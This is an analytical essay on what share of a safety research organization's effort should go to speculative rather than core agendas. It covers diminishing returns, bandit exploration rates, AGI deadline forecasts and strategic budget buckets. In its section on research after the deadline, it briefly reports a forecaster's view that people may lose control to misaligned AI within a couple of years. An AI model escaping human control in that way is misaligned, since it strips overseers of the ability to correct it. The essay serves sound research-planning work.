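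Even where logarithmic returns make a constant share best for a whole field, the best share for one organization depends on what the others do. Suppose the best speculative share for a field is 25 percent, and other organizations employ 300 people on core work and 20 on speculative work. An organization with 80 researchers would bring the total to 400, of whom 100 should do speculative work. The others employ only 20 of those, so all 80 of its researchers should do speculative work. If the others later hired 80 more people for speculative work, the total would be 480, of whom 120 should do speculative work. The others would already employ 100 of those, so the organization should keep only 20 researchers on speculative work and move 60 to core work.

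### Evidence on the shape of the curve

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, cited data on drug approvals, experience curves and the history of research as evidence for his law. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already proposed a logarithmic law of scientific progress in 1978, and Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested it on publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The law fitted both subjects except in their early phases, when a square-root law seemed to fit better. The relation between the number of researchers and the number of first-rate contributors also fluctuated a great deal.

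If young fields have square-root returns and mature ones have logarithmic returns, the best speculative share grows with the budget, because marginal returns are equal when core effort is proportional to the square root of speculative effort. If one speculative researcher is right for a team of 10, a team of 100 should have 42, and a team of 1,000 should have 753. The last figure is unrealistic, because an agenda with hundreds of researchers would probably no longer be in its early phase. But a fixed 10 percent could still be much too low for an organization that has grown tenfold.

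The history of drug research fits a logarithmic law fairly well. J.W. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Under a logarithmic law with steadily growing spending, the cost of each result rises as fast as spending does, so the decline would fit the law if spending had also grown about a hundredfold. After 2010 the number of drugs per dollar rose modestly, which does not fit a steady law. But each new drug had fewer eligible patients, so the value per dollar may not have risen.

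Whether research shows diminishing returns can depend on what is counted as output. According to the OECD, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind the doublings grew nearly twentyfold. Returns have diminished steeply if output is measured in doublings, but the number of transistors has grown more than ten million times, far faster than effort. In mathematics, Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns for new theorems and formulas, while the number of important contributions grew more slowly. A safety organization that judged its research by the number of papers could easily conclude that its returns were not diminishing.

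This may partly explain why economists' results vary so much. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reviewed eight studies of countries, universities and departments and found increasing, constant and decreasing returns, depending on the level and the field. Most of these studies counted papers, citations or patents. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) instead combined estimates from research on economic growth. On average, a 1 percent increase in research resources produced about 0.2 percent more new knowledge (α = 0.2). *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes one explanation, that people cannot easily do research in parallel without getting in each other's way.

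An α of 0.2 is fairly close to logarithmic returns and would lower the best share in the table only from 25 to 20 percent. But Sequeira and Neves found some publication bias and a lot of variation between estimates, which were higher when studies measured research resources by labor. None of these estimates compares core with speculative work, so the assumption that both follow the same curve is still untested.

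### Can 70-20-10 be right if the returns are 10-20-70?

Nagji and Tuff reported that transformational projects produced 70 percent of high-performing companies' long-term returns from innovation, and core projects produced 10 percent. If those companies divided their effort 70-20-10, transformational work would have returned 70/10, or 7, per unit of effort on average. That is 49 times the average return on core work, which would have been 10/70, or about 0.14.

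This doesn't prove that the companies should have done more transformational work, because the next project may be much worse than the average one. The marginal return is the average return multiplied by the elasticity, which is the percentage by which returns rise when effort rises by 1 percent. 70-20-10 is the best split only if the elasticity of core work is 49 times that of transformational work. In that case, even if doubling core work doubled its returns, doubling transformational work would raise the returns from that work by only about 1.4 percent.

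That might be true of a company with one brilliant idea and no others, but it is hard to believe of companies in general, especially if transformational projects are, as the article puts it, "the engines of blockbuster growth".

If the elasticities were equal instead, the companies would be putting far too little into new work. With square-root returns (α = 0.5), the reported figures imply that the best split is about 0.3 percent core, 4 percent adjacent and 96 percent transformational. With α = 0.2, the best split is about 4, 14 and 81 percent. Nagji and Tuff would not have recommended either split, since they thought new ventures were so risky that most companies had to stay heavily oriented toward core work.

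The most likely explanation is that the 70 percent figure is misleading because it comes only from high performers. Suppose only one in ten companies making the same investment got such returns and the others got nothing from it. Transformational work would then return about 5 times as much as core work on average, not 49 times. If only one in 49 succeeded, the advantage would disappear. Core work also keeps existing customers from leaving, and a measure of gains may miss the losses this prevents. Companies may still do too little new work, as the studies of exploration and market value suggested, but the returns in the 2012 article aren't enough to determine the size of the shortfall.

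### A minimum useful team size

Both formulas assume that the first researcher on an agenda adds more than the second. In some fields the opposite is true, because people need colleagues to talk to. If a team's output grows with the square of its size, one team of six produces twice as much as two teams of three. The split that equalizes marginal returns can then be the worst one instead of the best.

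In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) looked for this effect in the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which graded university research. In most subjects, the quality of work per person rose with group size up to a breakpoint, then rose more slowly or leveled off. They defined critical mass as half the breakpoint. The critical mass was about 6 people in applied mathematics, 13 in physics and 2 or fewer in pure mathematics. Computer science had three possible values, about 6, 16 and 25, perhaps because it combines several kinds of research.

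A 10 percent share reaches 6 people only in an organization of 60, and 25 only in one of 250, but these numbers are rough guides at best. Half the breakpoint is the size at which, in Kenna and Berche's model, a new recruit starts to add more to that group than to a large one. It is not a size below which they saw groups fail. Each group was also made up of a university's researchers in a whole subject, and a team with a single agenda may need fewer people. Good groups may grow because they are good, though Kenna and Berche argue that this can't be the main reason size and quality are linked. A follow-up, *Academic research groups* (2015), concedes that multiple citation analyses have found no evidence of a critical mass.

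There is also evidence against making groups too large. *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) warns against concentrating money, and *Pushing the complexity barrier* (Gros, 2012) recommends funding a range of small and medium projects over a few large ones. Gros based this on two cases, life expectancy and the reliability of weather forecasts, where he argues that results have grown much more slowly than resources.

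When the ideal share is too small for a useful team, an organization has to decide whether to round up or do no speculative work. In a group of 30 with square-root returns and *b*/*a* = 1/3, the ideal is 3 people on speculative work. If a useful team needs 6, the group should assign 6, because with these numbers any speculative share below 36 percent is better than none. If a useful team needs 13, or 43 percent of the group, it should do no speculative work or pool its effort with another organization. A fixed 10 percent would be wrong in both cases, because it would assign 3 people, too few for a useful team.

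### Work of one kind that helps the other

The calculation so far assumes that core and speculative work contribute to the total separately. But speculative research can also make core work more productive, for instance when a new theory leads to better tests. Suppose returns are logarithmic with *b*/*a* = 1/3, and each doubling of speculative effort also benefits core work as much as a 15 percent increase in core effort would. The best speculative share then rises from 25 to 35 percent. An organization that judges speculative agendas only by their own successes will therefore give them too little.

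If each kind of work is useless without the other, it makes more sense to multiply their contributions than to add them, which gives a value of core^*a* × speculative^*b*. The logarithm of this product is the original logarithmic formula, so the same split maximizes both, and the best speculative share is again *b*/(*a* + *b*). A fixed ratio can therefore make sense even if returns to each kind of work are not logarithmic.

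Peirce considered the opposite case, in which one kind of knowledge can replace another, and concluded that this reduces the work worth doing on each but increases the total. For example, a reliable theoretical guarantee that a model is honest would make many tests for deception unnecessary, and very good tests would make the guarantee less urgent. The more interchangeable two lines of work are, the less reason there is to keep a fixed balance between them and the more reason to favor whichever currently has the higher marginal return.

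### Uncertainty about the value of speculative work

An organization will rarely know *b* with much confidence, but if it wants the highest expected value, this uncertainty alone is no reason to do less speculative work. Value is proportional to *b* in both formulas, so it can use its average estimate of *b*. A 1 percent chance that *b* is 100, and otherwise 0, counts the same as certainty that it is 1.

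An organization has to average the possible values of *b* before it calculates the share for speculative work. Suppose returns are logarithmic, *a* is 3, and *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The average *b* is 1, so the best share is 25 percent. If one manager is sure that *b* is 0 and another is sure that it is 2, they will argue for 0 and 40 percent. Splitting the difference gives 20 percent, which is too low. This calculation also leaves out what the organization might learn about *b* by doing speculative work, which is a further reason to do some.

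Mistakes about the average matter more when returns diminish slowly. If the organization's best estimate of *b*/*a* is 1/3 but the true figure could be three times higher or lower, the best share is between 10 and 50 percent under logarithmic returns and between about 1 and 50 percent under square-root returns.

A moderately wrong share for speculative work may do little harm. If returns are logarithmic and the best share is 25 percent, choosing 20 percent does as much harm as losing less than 1 percent of the whole budget. Choosing 10 percent is equivalent to losing 9 percent of the budget, and choosing 1 percent is equivalent to losing 45 percent. If returns follow a square root and the best share is 10 percent, dropping speculative work altogether is equivalent to losing only a tenth of the budget.

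## Should the speculative share change over time?

The formulas for the best share treat the weights *a* and *b* as known, but an organization mostly learns what its options are worth by trying them. The standard model of such learning is the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, each with an unknown average payout, and chooses one to play each round. Playing the machine with the best record is called exploitation, and trying another is called exploration. A strategy is usually measured by its regret, which is how much less the gambler wins on average than by always playing the best machine.

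### Exploring at a constant rate

The ε-greedy strategy is the most like a fixed allocation ratio. In each round the gambler picks a machine at random with probability ε, and otherwise plays the one with the best record. Suppose two machines' average payouts differ by Δ, and ε is 10 percent. Over 1,000 rounds the gambler makes about 100 random choices. About half of these land on the worse machine, which reduces the expected winnings by about 50Δ.

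This loss never stops growing. *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* (2017) shows that, in general, the loss per round settles at a constant proportional to ε. After a million rounds the gambler has lost about 50,000Δ, although it was clear long before then which machine was better.

In *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved that the gambler can do much better by letting ε fall in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the round number, because regret then grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no strategy can beat logarithmic growth in the long run, so a better strategy could improve only the constant factor.

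The long run can be very long, however. The exploration rate in the proof is

ε = *cK*/(*d*²*n*)

where *K* is the number of machines, *d* is a lower bound on the gap between the best machine and the second best, and *c* is a constant of about 5 or more. Take two machines that pay out 90 and 60 percent of the time, one of the cases that Auer and colleagues tested. With *c* = 5 and *d* = 0.3, the gambler explores in each of the first 111 rounds and at a rate of 111/*n* after that. Counting only the random choices, this costs about 178Δ over 1,000 rounds, more than three times as much as exploring 10 percent of the time. The falling rate becomes cheaper only after about 5,400 rounds. By round 100,000 it has cost about 430Δ, compared with 5,000Δ for the constant rate.

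A smaller *c* can work much better, but the gambler has to guess it. Auer and colleagues ran simulations of 100,000 rounds with seven sets of payouts. A well-tuned falling rate was almost always the best strategy, but no single value of *c* worked reasonably well for all seven, and performance dropped quickly when *c* was wrong. The formula also needs a value for *d*, which is part of what the gambler is trying to learn. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey of the field, adds that the guarantee depends on *d* more heavily than it should.

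Some practical evidence also supports keeping the rate constant. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) used only constant rates in its experiments because Vermorel and Mohri had found no practical advantage in lowering them over time. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) concludes that not exploring at all, though not optimal in general, is highly competitive over short time spans in many practical problems.

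Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, does not require a rate set in advance. The gambler plays each machine with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best one, given the results so far. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, proved that its regret also grows logarithmically. An organization following this rule would give an agenda 10 percent of its effort while it saw a 10 percent chance that the agenda was its best option, and would adjust that share as the evidence changed rather than on a schedule.

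Regret may also be the wrong measure for a safety organization. It adds up the losses from every round, while the organization may care mainly about which method it has when advanced AI arrives. *Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits for Real-Time Strategy Games* shows that these aims conflict. A lower ε reduces regret but makes the final choice worse, and a gambler who only explores has the highest regret and the best final choice. In 100 rounds with two machines, a gambler who explores 10 percent of the time makes only about five random plays of each machine, compared with about 50 under pure exploration. An organization that expects to use its results only at the end should therefore explore more than the results on regret suggest, as long as it leaves enough time to develop the method it picks.

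### When the options change

A falling exploration rate makes sense if the payouts stay the same, because the gambler eventually knows enough. If the payouts drift, old results become misleading and a machine that was worse may become the best. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that strategies designed for fixed payouts fail to track such changes.

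Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, worked out how much a gambler loses when average payouts change over time. They limited the total change over the whole game but allowed it to happen gradually or in jumps. The gambler then has to decide how many past results to use, because using more reduces random error but increases the risk of relying on outdated ones.

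If the limit on the total change in payouts is the same however long the game lasts, worst-case regret over *T* rounds grows at least as fast as *T*^(2/3), compared with √*T* when payouts are fixed. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, these rates give a regret of 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Their strategy comes close to this limit by discarding, at regular intervals, everything the gambler has learned and starting again. They simulated it with two machines that gradually and repeatedly traded places as the better one. The gambler switched to the better machine soon after each change but never stopped trying the other one.

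The case that matters most for a fixed ratio is steady drift, where payouts keep changing at the same rate indefinitely. No strategy can then keep regret from growing in proportion to *T*, and the best exploration rate no longer depends on how long the game lasts. If payouts lie between 0 and 1 and can change by *v* per round, the formulas of Besbes and colleagues for two machines give a random share of about

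0.85*v*^(1/3)

With a drift of 0.0016 per round, the share of exploration is 10 percent, with the strategy starting over about every 80 rounds. If the drift were eight times as fast, the share would double. The strategy is designed for the worst case, so these numbers shouldn't be used to set an actual budget. But they do show that a constant share of exploration makes sense when the options keep changing at about the same rate. An organization whose field is speeding up should explore more than it used to.

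### How research differs from slot machines

A slot machine's average payout stays the same however often it is played, so a gambler who knows which machine is best should play only that one. Research usually has diminishing returns, so even an organization that knew the exact value of its agendas would keep dividing its effort among them. With logarithmic returns, it would give speculative work a share of *b*/(*a* + *b*). The bandit results apply only to the extra effort the organization spends on learning how valuable its agendas are. That extra effort may shrink toward zero as the organization learns, but the total speculative share would stay well above zero.

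Research results also come late. If each result took five years and had to come before the next choice, 1,000 rounds would take 5,000 years. An organization with ten years would get two rounds, so mathematical results about the long run are of little use to it. It can run several agendas at once, but it has to choose most of them before it knows how the others turned out. Agrawal and Goyal say that Thompson sampling keeps regret small even when feedback is delayed. This is plausibly because it spreads choices over several options while the gambler waits, whereas someone who always picks the current favorite will repeat the same choice until a result arrives.

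One line of research can also inform another, as when a failed safety proof shows which failures to test for. The guarantees of Auer and colleagues still hold if the machines' payouts are related, but their strategies don't make use of the relationship. Gamblers in these models see only the payouts of the machines they play, whereas researchers can read about agendas funded by others. This reduces how much each organization has to explore itself, but it also tempts all of them to leave the exploring to others.

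Finally, a research team that loses its funding breaks up, while a slot machine is still there if the gambler returns to it in five years. Suppose a group of 60 people starts with half its effort on speculative work and lets the share fall as 1/*t*, where *t* is the year. By year ten the share is 5 percent, or three people. That may be too few to make progress on anything, and rebuilding the team would take time if the speculative work started to look more promising.

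### How long is a horizon?

Projects vary a great deal in how long they take to produce results, and this led to a public disagreement about the three horizons. In *The Fatal Flaw of the Three Horizons Model*, Steve Blank argued in 2019 that disruptive ideas can now arrive as fast as improvements to existing products. He wrote that some organizations defined horizon 1 as 3 to 12 months away, horizon 2 as 24 to 36 months and horizon 3 as 36 to 72 months. He thought this had made sense in the twentieth century, when new ideas took years to engineer. But Uber combined existing smartphones and drivers into a new business model, and established companies that expected disruption to take years could be caught unprepared. Blank accepted that some horizon 3 projects still take a long time.

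Mehrdad Baghai, one of the framework's creators, replied in the comments. He agreed that the time to horizon 3 had been getting shorter but said that the periods "were never intended to be fixed" and that each company had to set its own. When he and his co-authors wrote the book, some semiconductor companies saw horizon 3 as 18 months away, while some forest products companies saw it as 10 to 20 years away. He added that even a disruptive product can belong in horizon 1, because the horizons depend on when a business earns money.

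Blank accepted the correction but said people had come to attach set times to the horizons, and he had wanted to warn them against it. A reader named Brian gave an example from the drug industry, where a company might put biosimilars (near-copies of existing biological drugs) in horizon 1 and digital products in horizon 3, though the biosimilars could take five to seven years to develop and the digital products two or three. Brian said many of his clients treated "disruptive" and "long-term" as the same thing.

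Baghai describes the framework correctly, though people often use it the way Blank says they do. Another comment suggests they were partly measuring different things. Uber disrupted the taxi business quickly but had still not made a profit more than ten years after its first pitch to investors, so by Baghai's definition it had not yet reached horizon 1.

Some speculative agendas may produce results sooner than core work. One that reuses existing models and tools might give a usable method within a year, while a better version of a familiar test might take three. A safety organization would have to estimate each agenda's lead time, and these estimates matter a lot if there is a deadline.

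### Adding a deadline

Suppose the time left to influence advanced AI could run out at any moment, with a constant yearly hazard λ. A hazard of 0.1 means roughly a 10 percent chance that it runs out within a year. If research that comes too late is worthless, work with a lead time of *L* years keeps a fraction

e^(−λ*L*)

of its value on average, because this is the chance that it is ready in time. The hazard follows from the median deadline, the date by which there is a 50 percent chance that time has run out. It is 0.69 divided by the number of years until then. Work whose lead time equals the median keeps half its value, and work that takes twice as long keeps a quarter.

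If returns are logarithmic and speculative work has a third of the weight of core work, the best speculative share without a deadline is 25 percent. If core work takes one year and speculative work takes five, a median deadline seven years away leaves core work with 91 percent of its value and speculative work with 61 percent. This lowers the ratio of speculative to core weight, *b*/*a*, from 0.33 to 0.22 and the best speculative share to about 18 percent. With a median of three years, the share falls to about 12 percent.

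The effect is larger if returns diminish more slowly. With square-root returns, the best speculative share is 10 percent without a deadline, 5 percent with a median deadline of seven years, and 2 percent with a median of three.

A constant percentage also makes sense when the hazard is constant. If a year passes and the hazard is the same, the median is still seven years away and the best share is still 18 percent. But if everyone knew that time would run out in exactly seven years, the organization should give speculative work 25 percent for the first two years and then start no more of it, because nothing that takes five years could finish in time.

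### Forecasts of the deadline

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of cognitive work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028.

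People who work on AI safety do not always expect AGI sooner than the companies do. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey about when AI would have a 50 percent chance of being able to automate more than 90 percent of the roles in the 2025 economy. Their median answer was 2033, and the middle half ran from 2031 to 2036. The definition included physical jobs, which made some of the dates later.

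The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a different milestone. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is at the other end of the range, with a median of 2040 for full automation in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. He still sees about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass human experts in a rapid "intelligence explosion" before 2029.

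The table treats each forecast as a median deadline and keeps the other assumptions of the example.

| Median deadline | Forecast that roughly matches | Value kept by core work | Value kept by speculative work | Best speculative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Lifland and colleagues | 50% | 3% | 2% |
| 2 years | Hassabis, early end | 71% | 18% | 8% |
| 3 years | Hassabis, late end | 79% | 31% | 12% |
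| 7 years | February 2026 survey | 91% | 61% | 18% |
| 14 years | Erdil | 95% | 78% | 21% |
| No deadline | | 100% | 100% | 25% |

Legg's forecast would give a share of less than 1 percent, which shows why it is risky to use any AI milestone as the deadline. The forecasts describe different events, and none necessarily marks the point when safety research stops mattering. Safety research could lose its influence earlier, for instance if companies settle on a way of training their models and become unwilling to change it.

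Recent experience somewhat favors the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that professional forecasters, the public and AI experts had mostly expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders predicted for six months' time to take 6 to 18 months. If the same correction applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would be two to nine years away and the best speculative share would be between 8 and 20 percent. This is a rough guess, because Todd was testing much shorter forecasts.

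The forecasts also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he thought it would probably arrive in 2027. If an organization recalculated its speculative share after every update, it could start five-year projects and cancel them within months.

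As with an uncertain *b*, an organization that is unsure whom to believe should average the chances that its work will be ready in time, then calculate the speculative share from that average. If it thinks median deadlines of 1 year and 14 years are equally plausible, the correct share is 16 percent, whereas averaging the two shares in the table gives 12. The correct share is higher because speculative work, though probably useful only if the deadline is late, is worth quite a lot in that case. Using only the overall median, about three years here, would also give roughly 12 percent, because the median doesn't fully account for the chance of a late deadline.

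By contrast, assuming a constant hazard makes little difference for the survey. The respondents' median date for a 25 percent chance of AGI was 2030, later than a constant hazard would imply, so they seem to expect the risk to rise over time. A rising hazard that fits both dates gives a share of about 19 percent instead of 18.

### Faster research and research after the deadline

One reply to the deadline argument is that AI will make research faster. The evaluation group METR estimated in the fall of 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI sped up safety research by the same factor, the lead times in the example would fall from one and five years to about seven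 months and three years. With a median deadline three years away, the best speculative share would rise from 12 to 16 percent.

But AI that speeds up safety research can also bring the deadline closer. The formula depends on lead time and the median deadline only through their ratio, so the best share would not change if AI shortened both by the same factor. Speculative work may also benefit less from AI than core work, since automated research has so far done best on problems with measurable results. If AI made only core work 1.7 times as fast, the speculative share would fall slightly, to 11 percent.

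A stronger reply is that research may still matter after the deadline. AGI might arrive without ending people's influence, and they could then use earlier research to make the next systems safer. The formula gives late research no value. If late research is worth half as much as timely research, the best speculative share rises from 12 to 20 percent with a three-year median and from 2 to 19 percent with a one-year median. The best share can therefore depend more on the value of research after AGI than on when AGI arrives.

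Whether the speculative share should change over time depends on what people expect advanced AI to do. In Patel's interview, Kokotajlo says that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years. If he is right, research that produces results after that may be worth almost nothing. Someone who expects AI to remain fairly cooperative, or governments to slow its development, has much more reason to start work that takes five years. Two organizations could agree on when AGI will arrive and on the value of speculative research, and still choose very different shares.

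## Why reserve a share in advance, and do reserved shares hold?

The argument for reserving a share before seeing the projects is that people do not compare core and speculative work fairly. If they did, an organization would have little need for a reserved share. It could fund the best of this year's proposals, core or speculative, and accept whatever percentages resulted.

Core work has clearer evidence behind it than speculative work, and more people ask for it. An executive quoted in *Where Are All the Breakthrough New Products?* said his company had to do so many small projects that there was "simply nothing left over" for the bigger, longer-term ones. Each small project may have been a sensible choice. *Innovation Portfolio Management*, by Si, Loch and Kavadias, draws on feedback from 70 chief executives and chief technology officers of large organizations, whose innovation budgets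 often went to incremental projects or somebody's pet cause. Si and his co-authors think the standardized methods for choosing projects are often the cause, though senior leaders tend to blame weak strategy or a lack of creativity.

Public research funders have a similar problem. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026), a practitioner's account based on European programs, points out that reviewers must decide before anyone has the knowledge the research would produce, so they can judge only the written plan. A proposal that honestly says something is not yet known tends to score lower on criteria meant to ensure accountability. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) cites several studies concluding that competitive funding puts high-risk research at a disadvantage, and adds that researchers may therefore stop proposing it. But groundbreaking results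 would probably be rare under any system, so their rarity alone does not show that reviewers are biased.

Even managers who judge a project correctly may have personal reasons to turn it down. Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias, in *Organizational Enablers for NPD Portfolio Selection*, model two managers who run a risky project together. If it succeeds, each gets a share of the profit. If it fails, each suffers a penalty in proportion to the resources wasted, mostly through damage to their careers. Suppose each manager's share is 10 percent, the penalty is 0.5 per unit wasted, and the project would either gain 9 or lose 1. After paying both managers, the company should go ahead if the chance of success is above about 12 percent, but each manager would want a chance of at least 36 percent. The managers in this model don't dislike risk itself, so replacing them with bolder people would not help.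 Raising each manager's share to 25 percent would align their interests with the company's, but few research organizations pay anyone a quarter of the profit.

A long project that competes for money every year also has to win more than once. With an 80 percent chance of winning each round, a five-year project has only a 33 percent chance of being funded for all five years.

Even so, a reserve is not always better than competition. Suppose the next core project is always worth 3, while the best speculative project is worth 5 in good years and 2 in bad ones, and the two kinds of year are equally common. A committee that judged correctly would fund speculative work only in good years and get 4 on average. A committee that undervalued speculative work by half would never fund it and would get 3. Reserving the money for speculative work every year would yield 3.5 on average, more than the biased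 committee would get but less than the accurate one.

In this example, a committee that undervalued speculative work by less than 40 percent would still make the right choice every year and beat the reserve. A reserve is therefore justified only if reviewers favor safe work strongly enough to reject projects that were worth funding.

### The models behind strategic buckets

Researchers who study product development call such a reserved budget a strategic bucket. The main theoretical treatment, *A Theoretical Framework for Managing the New Product Development Portfolio* (Chao and Kavadias, 2008), compares incremental and radical innovation, which correspond roughly to core and speculative work. It concludes that the right balance depends on how long the company commits to a program.

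In their model, a program costs *c* per period and has a probability *p* of succeeding in each period. Success brings a value *V* and ends the program. If the company promises *m* periods of funding and does not discount the future, the program's expected value is

(*pV* − *c*) · (1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*) / *p*

The first factor is the expected gain from one period of work. The second is the expected number of periods until the program succeeds or the money runs out.

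Chao and Kavadias assume that core work is cheaper, succeeds more often and has the higher expected gain in any one period, while speculative work gains more when it succeeds. For example, core work might cost 1 a year for a 50 percent chance of gaining 10, and speculative work might cost 2 a year for a 10 percent chance of gaining 40. A year of core work is then worth 4 on average after costs, and a year of speculative work is worth 2.

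| Years of funding promised | Value of core work | Value of speculative work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 13.0 |

A manager who compares core and speculative work one year at a time will choose core work every time, and each choice will be correct for that year. But the core program has usually succeeded within two or three years and then produces nothing more, while the speculative program still has a chance at the large prize. With these numbers, speculative work is the better choice if the company can commit to at least five years. The commitment needed is shorter if speculative work costs less or is more likely to succeed, and longer if core work is more valuable.

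The result depends heavily on the assumption that a program ends with its first success. If the core team could always move on to another improvement just as good, it would gain 4 every year and the speculative team would gain 2, so speculative work would never catch up. The argument for a bucket therefore holds only if core improvements run out or become less valuable. That is plausible for many products and for any safety test that models have nearly stopped failing, but less plausible for a team with a long list of dangerous failures that it knows how to fix.

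The model also does not show that a company has to commit itself in advance. In an appendix, Chao and Kavadias let the manager choose again in every period, with a known end date. The best plan is then to start with speculative work and switch once to core work, near the end. In the example, a manager with ten years would do speculative work for up to eight years and core work in the last two, with an expected gain of 14.0, compared with 13.0 from committing to speculative work for all ten. A manager who looks far enough ahead therefore does slightly better without a bucket. The bucket helps managers who look only one year ahead, or whose bosses do.

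(Part of the reason that speculative work comes first is a quirk of the model. An early success in core work ends the search and gives up the chance at the larger prize. A real organization could bank the small success and keep looking.)

### When the money may stop early

Chao and Kavadias also considered disruptions that cut a program short. Suppose the company plans for ten years, but a change in technology or the market may stop the work after two. If the work does stop early, speculative work does worse than core work, at 3.8 against 6.0. With the numbers above, core work becomes the better choice if the chance of an early stop is more than about 70 percent.

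They then simulated more complicated products, each with 15 features that could be in either of two states. The value of one feature could depend on the states of others. Core programs changed few features at a time, while speculative programs changed many. Speculative work did better the more the features depended on one another, probably because small changes soon reached a point where every further small change made the product worse. Core work did better the more often the environment changed.

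This differs from the bandit results, in which faster drift called for more exploration, because exploration can take much longer to produce results in Chao and Kavadias's model. A gambler who tries another slot machine learns something at once, while a speculative program in the model may need many undisturbed years. So a fast-changing field is a reason to run more quick tests of unfamiliar ideas and to be more careful about long projects that a change could make worthless. Combining both in a single "speculative" share hides the difference between them.

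A different model, in Hutchison-Krupat and Kavadias's *Strategic Resource Allocation* (2015), concerns who should decide how much to spend when project managers know more about their projects than senior managers do. Senior managers can set the amount themselves or let project managers use their better information to choose it. No single process is always best, but delegation works better for more challenging projects. Penalties for failure can make a company pursue less and turn down profitable projects, but they also make strategic buckets effective. With a bucket, the company may spend as much on each project as it would if everyone had the same information. This is probably because a manager who could spend freely without penalty would use the whole bucket, whereas one held responsible for waste stops when further spending no longer seems worthwhile.

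The penalties that control spending inside a bucket also make managers avoid risky projects. If a failed agenda hurts a researcher's career, money reserved for speculative agendas will mostly attract the safest proposals that qualify as speculative.

*Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026) supports a budget set in advance for another reason. It models a headquarters that has no reliable beliefs about the projects it may be offered and a manager who wants her department to grow. Headquarters fears both missing an exceptional opportunity and paying for a bad one. If it cannot offer the manager extra pay, the best policy is to cap her budget and let her invest as she sees fit within it. She leaves part of the money unspent when the opportunities are poor. The model fits speculative research well in one respect, since nobody has good estimates of what such research will bring. But most reserved shares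 set a minimum rather than a cap. The model is also about managers who want to spend too much on their projects, while the usual complaint about speculative research is that organizations spend too little on it.

There is little direct evidence that companies with buckets do better. Upland Software's *Developing a Product Innovation Technology Strategy* (2017) reports a survey of product developers in which 41.4 percent of the top performers used strategic buckets, compared with 15.4 percent of the poor performers. The difference is large, but good companies may simply manage everything more formally.

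### The case for moving money instead

The best-known evidence against fixed shares comes from McKinsey, the firm that popularized the three horizons. *How to put your money where your strategy is* (Hall, Lovallo and Musters, 2012) studied 1,616 American companies with at least two lines of business from 1990 to 2005. It measured how much of each company's capital spending moved between its business units, and compared this with total returns to shareholders (dividends plus changes in the share price).

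| Companies | Average yearly return to shareholders |
|---|---|
| The third that moved the least capital | 7.8% |
| Middle third | 8.9% |
| The third that moved the most | 10.2% |

The companies in the top third moved 56 percent of their capital on average over the 15 years. Compounded over that period, the gap of 2.4 percentage points a year would have made an investment in the most active companies worth about 40 percent more than one in the least active. The active companies were also 13 percent more likely to avoid bankruptcy or acquisition. About a third of the business units in the sample got almost exactly the same capital each year as the year before.

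Hall and his co-authors blame much of this on habit and internal politics. In a business game, they asked senior executives to divide a capital budget among the same fictitious businesses, using the same forecasts of growth and returns. Executives who saw only the forecasts allocated the money in line with them. Those who also saw the previous year's budget stayed much closer to that budget, although it had little to do with future returns and nobody's job depended on the answer. A fixed ratio could easily have the same effect, since an organization that has given speculative work 10 percent for years will probably find reasons to do so again.

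The study does not show that moving capital caused the higher returns. If one business unit happens to develop a very successful product, the company will invest more in that unit and its shareholders will do well, whether or not its managers are good at reallocating capital. The researchers got similar results after adjusting for growth in sales and assets, which only partly addresses this problem.

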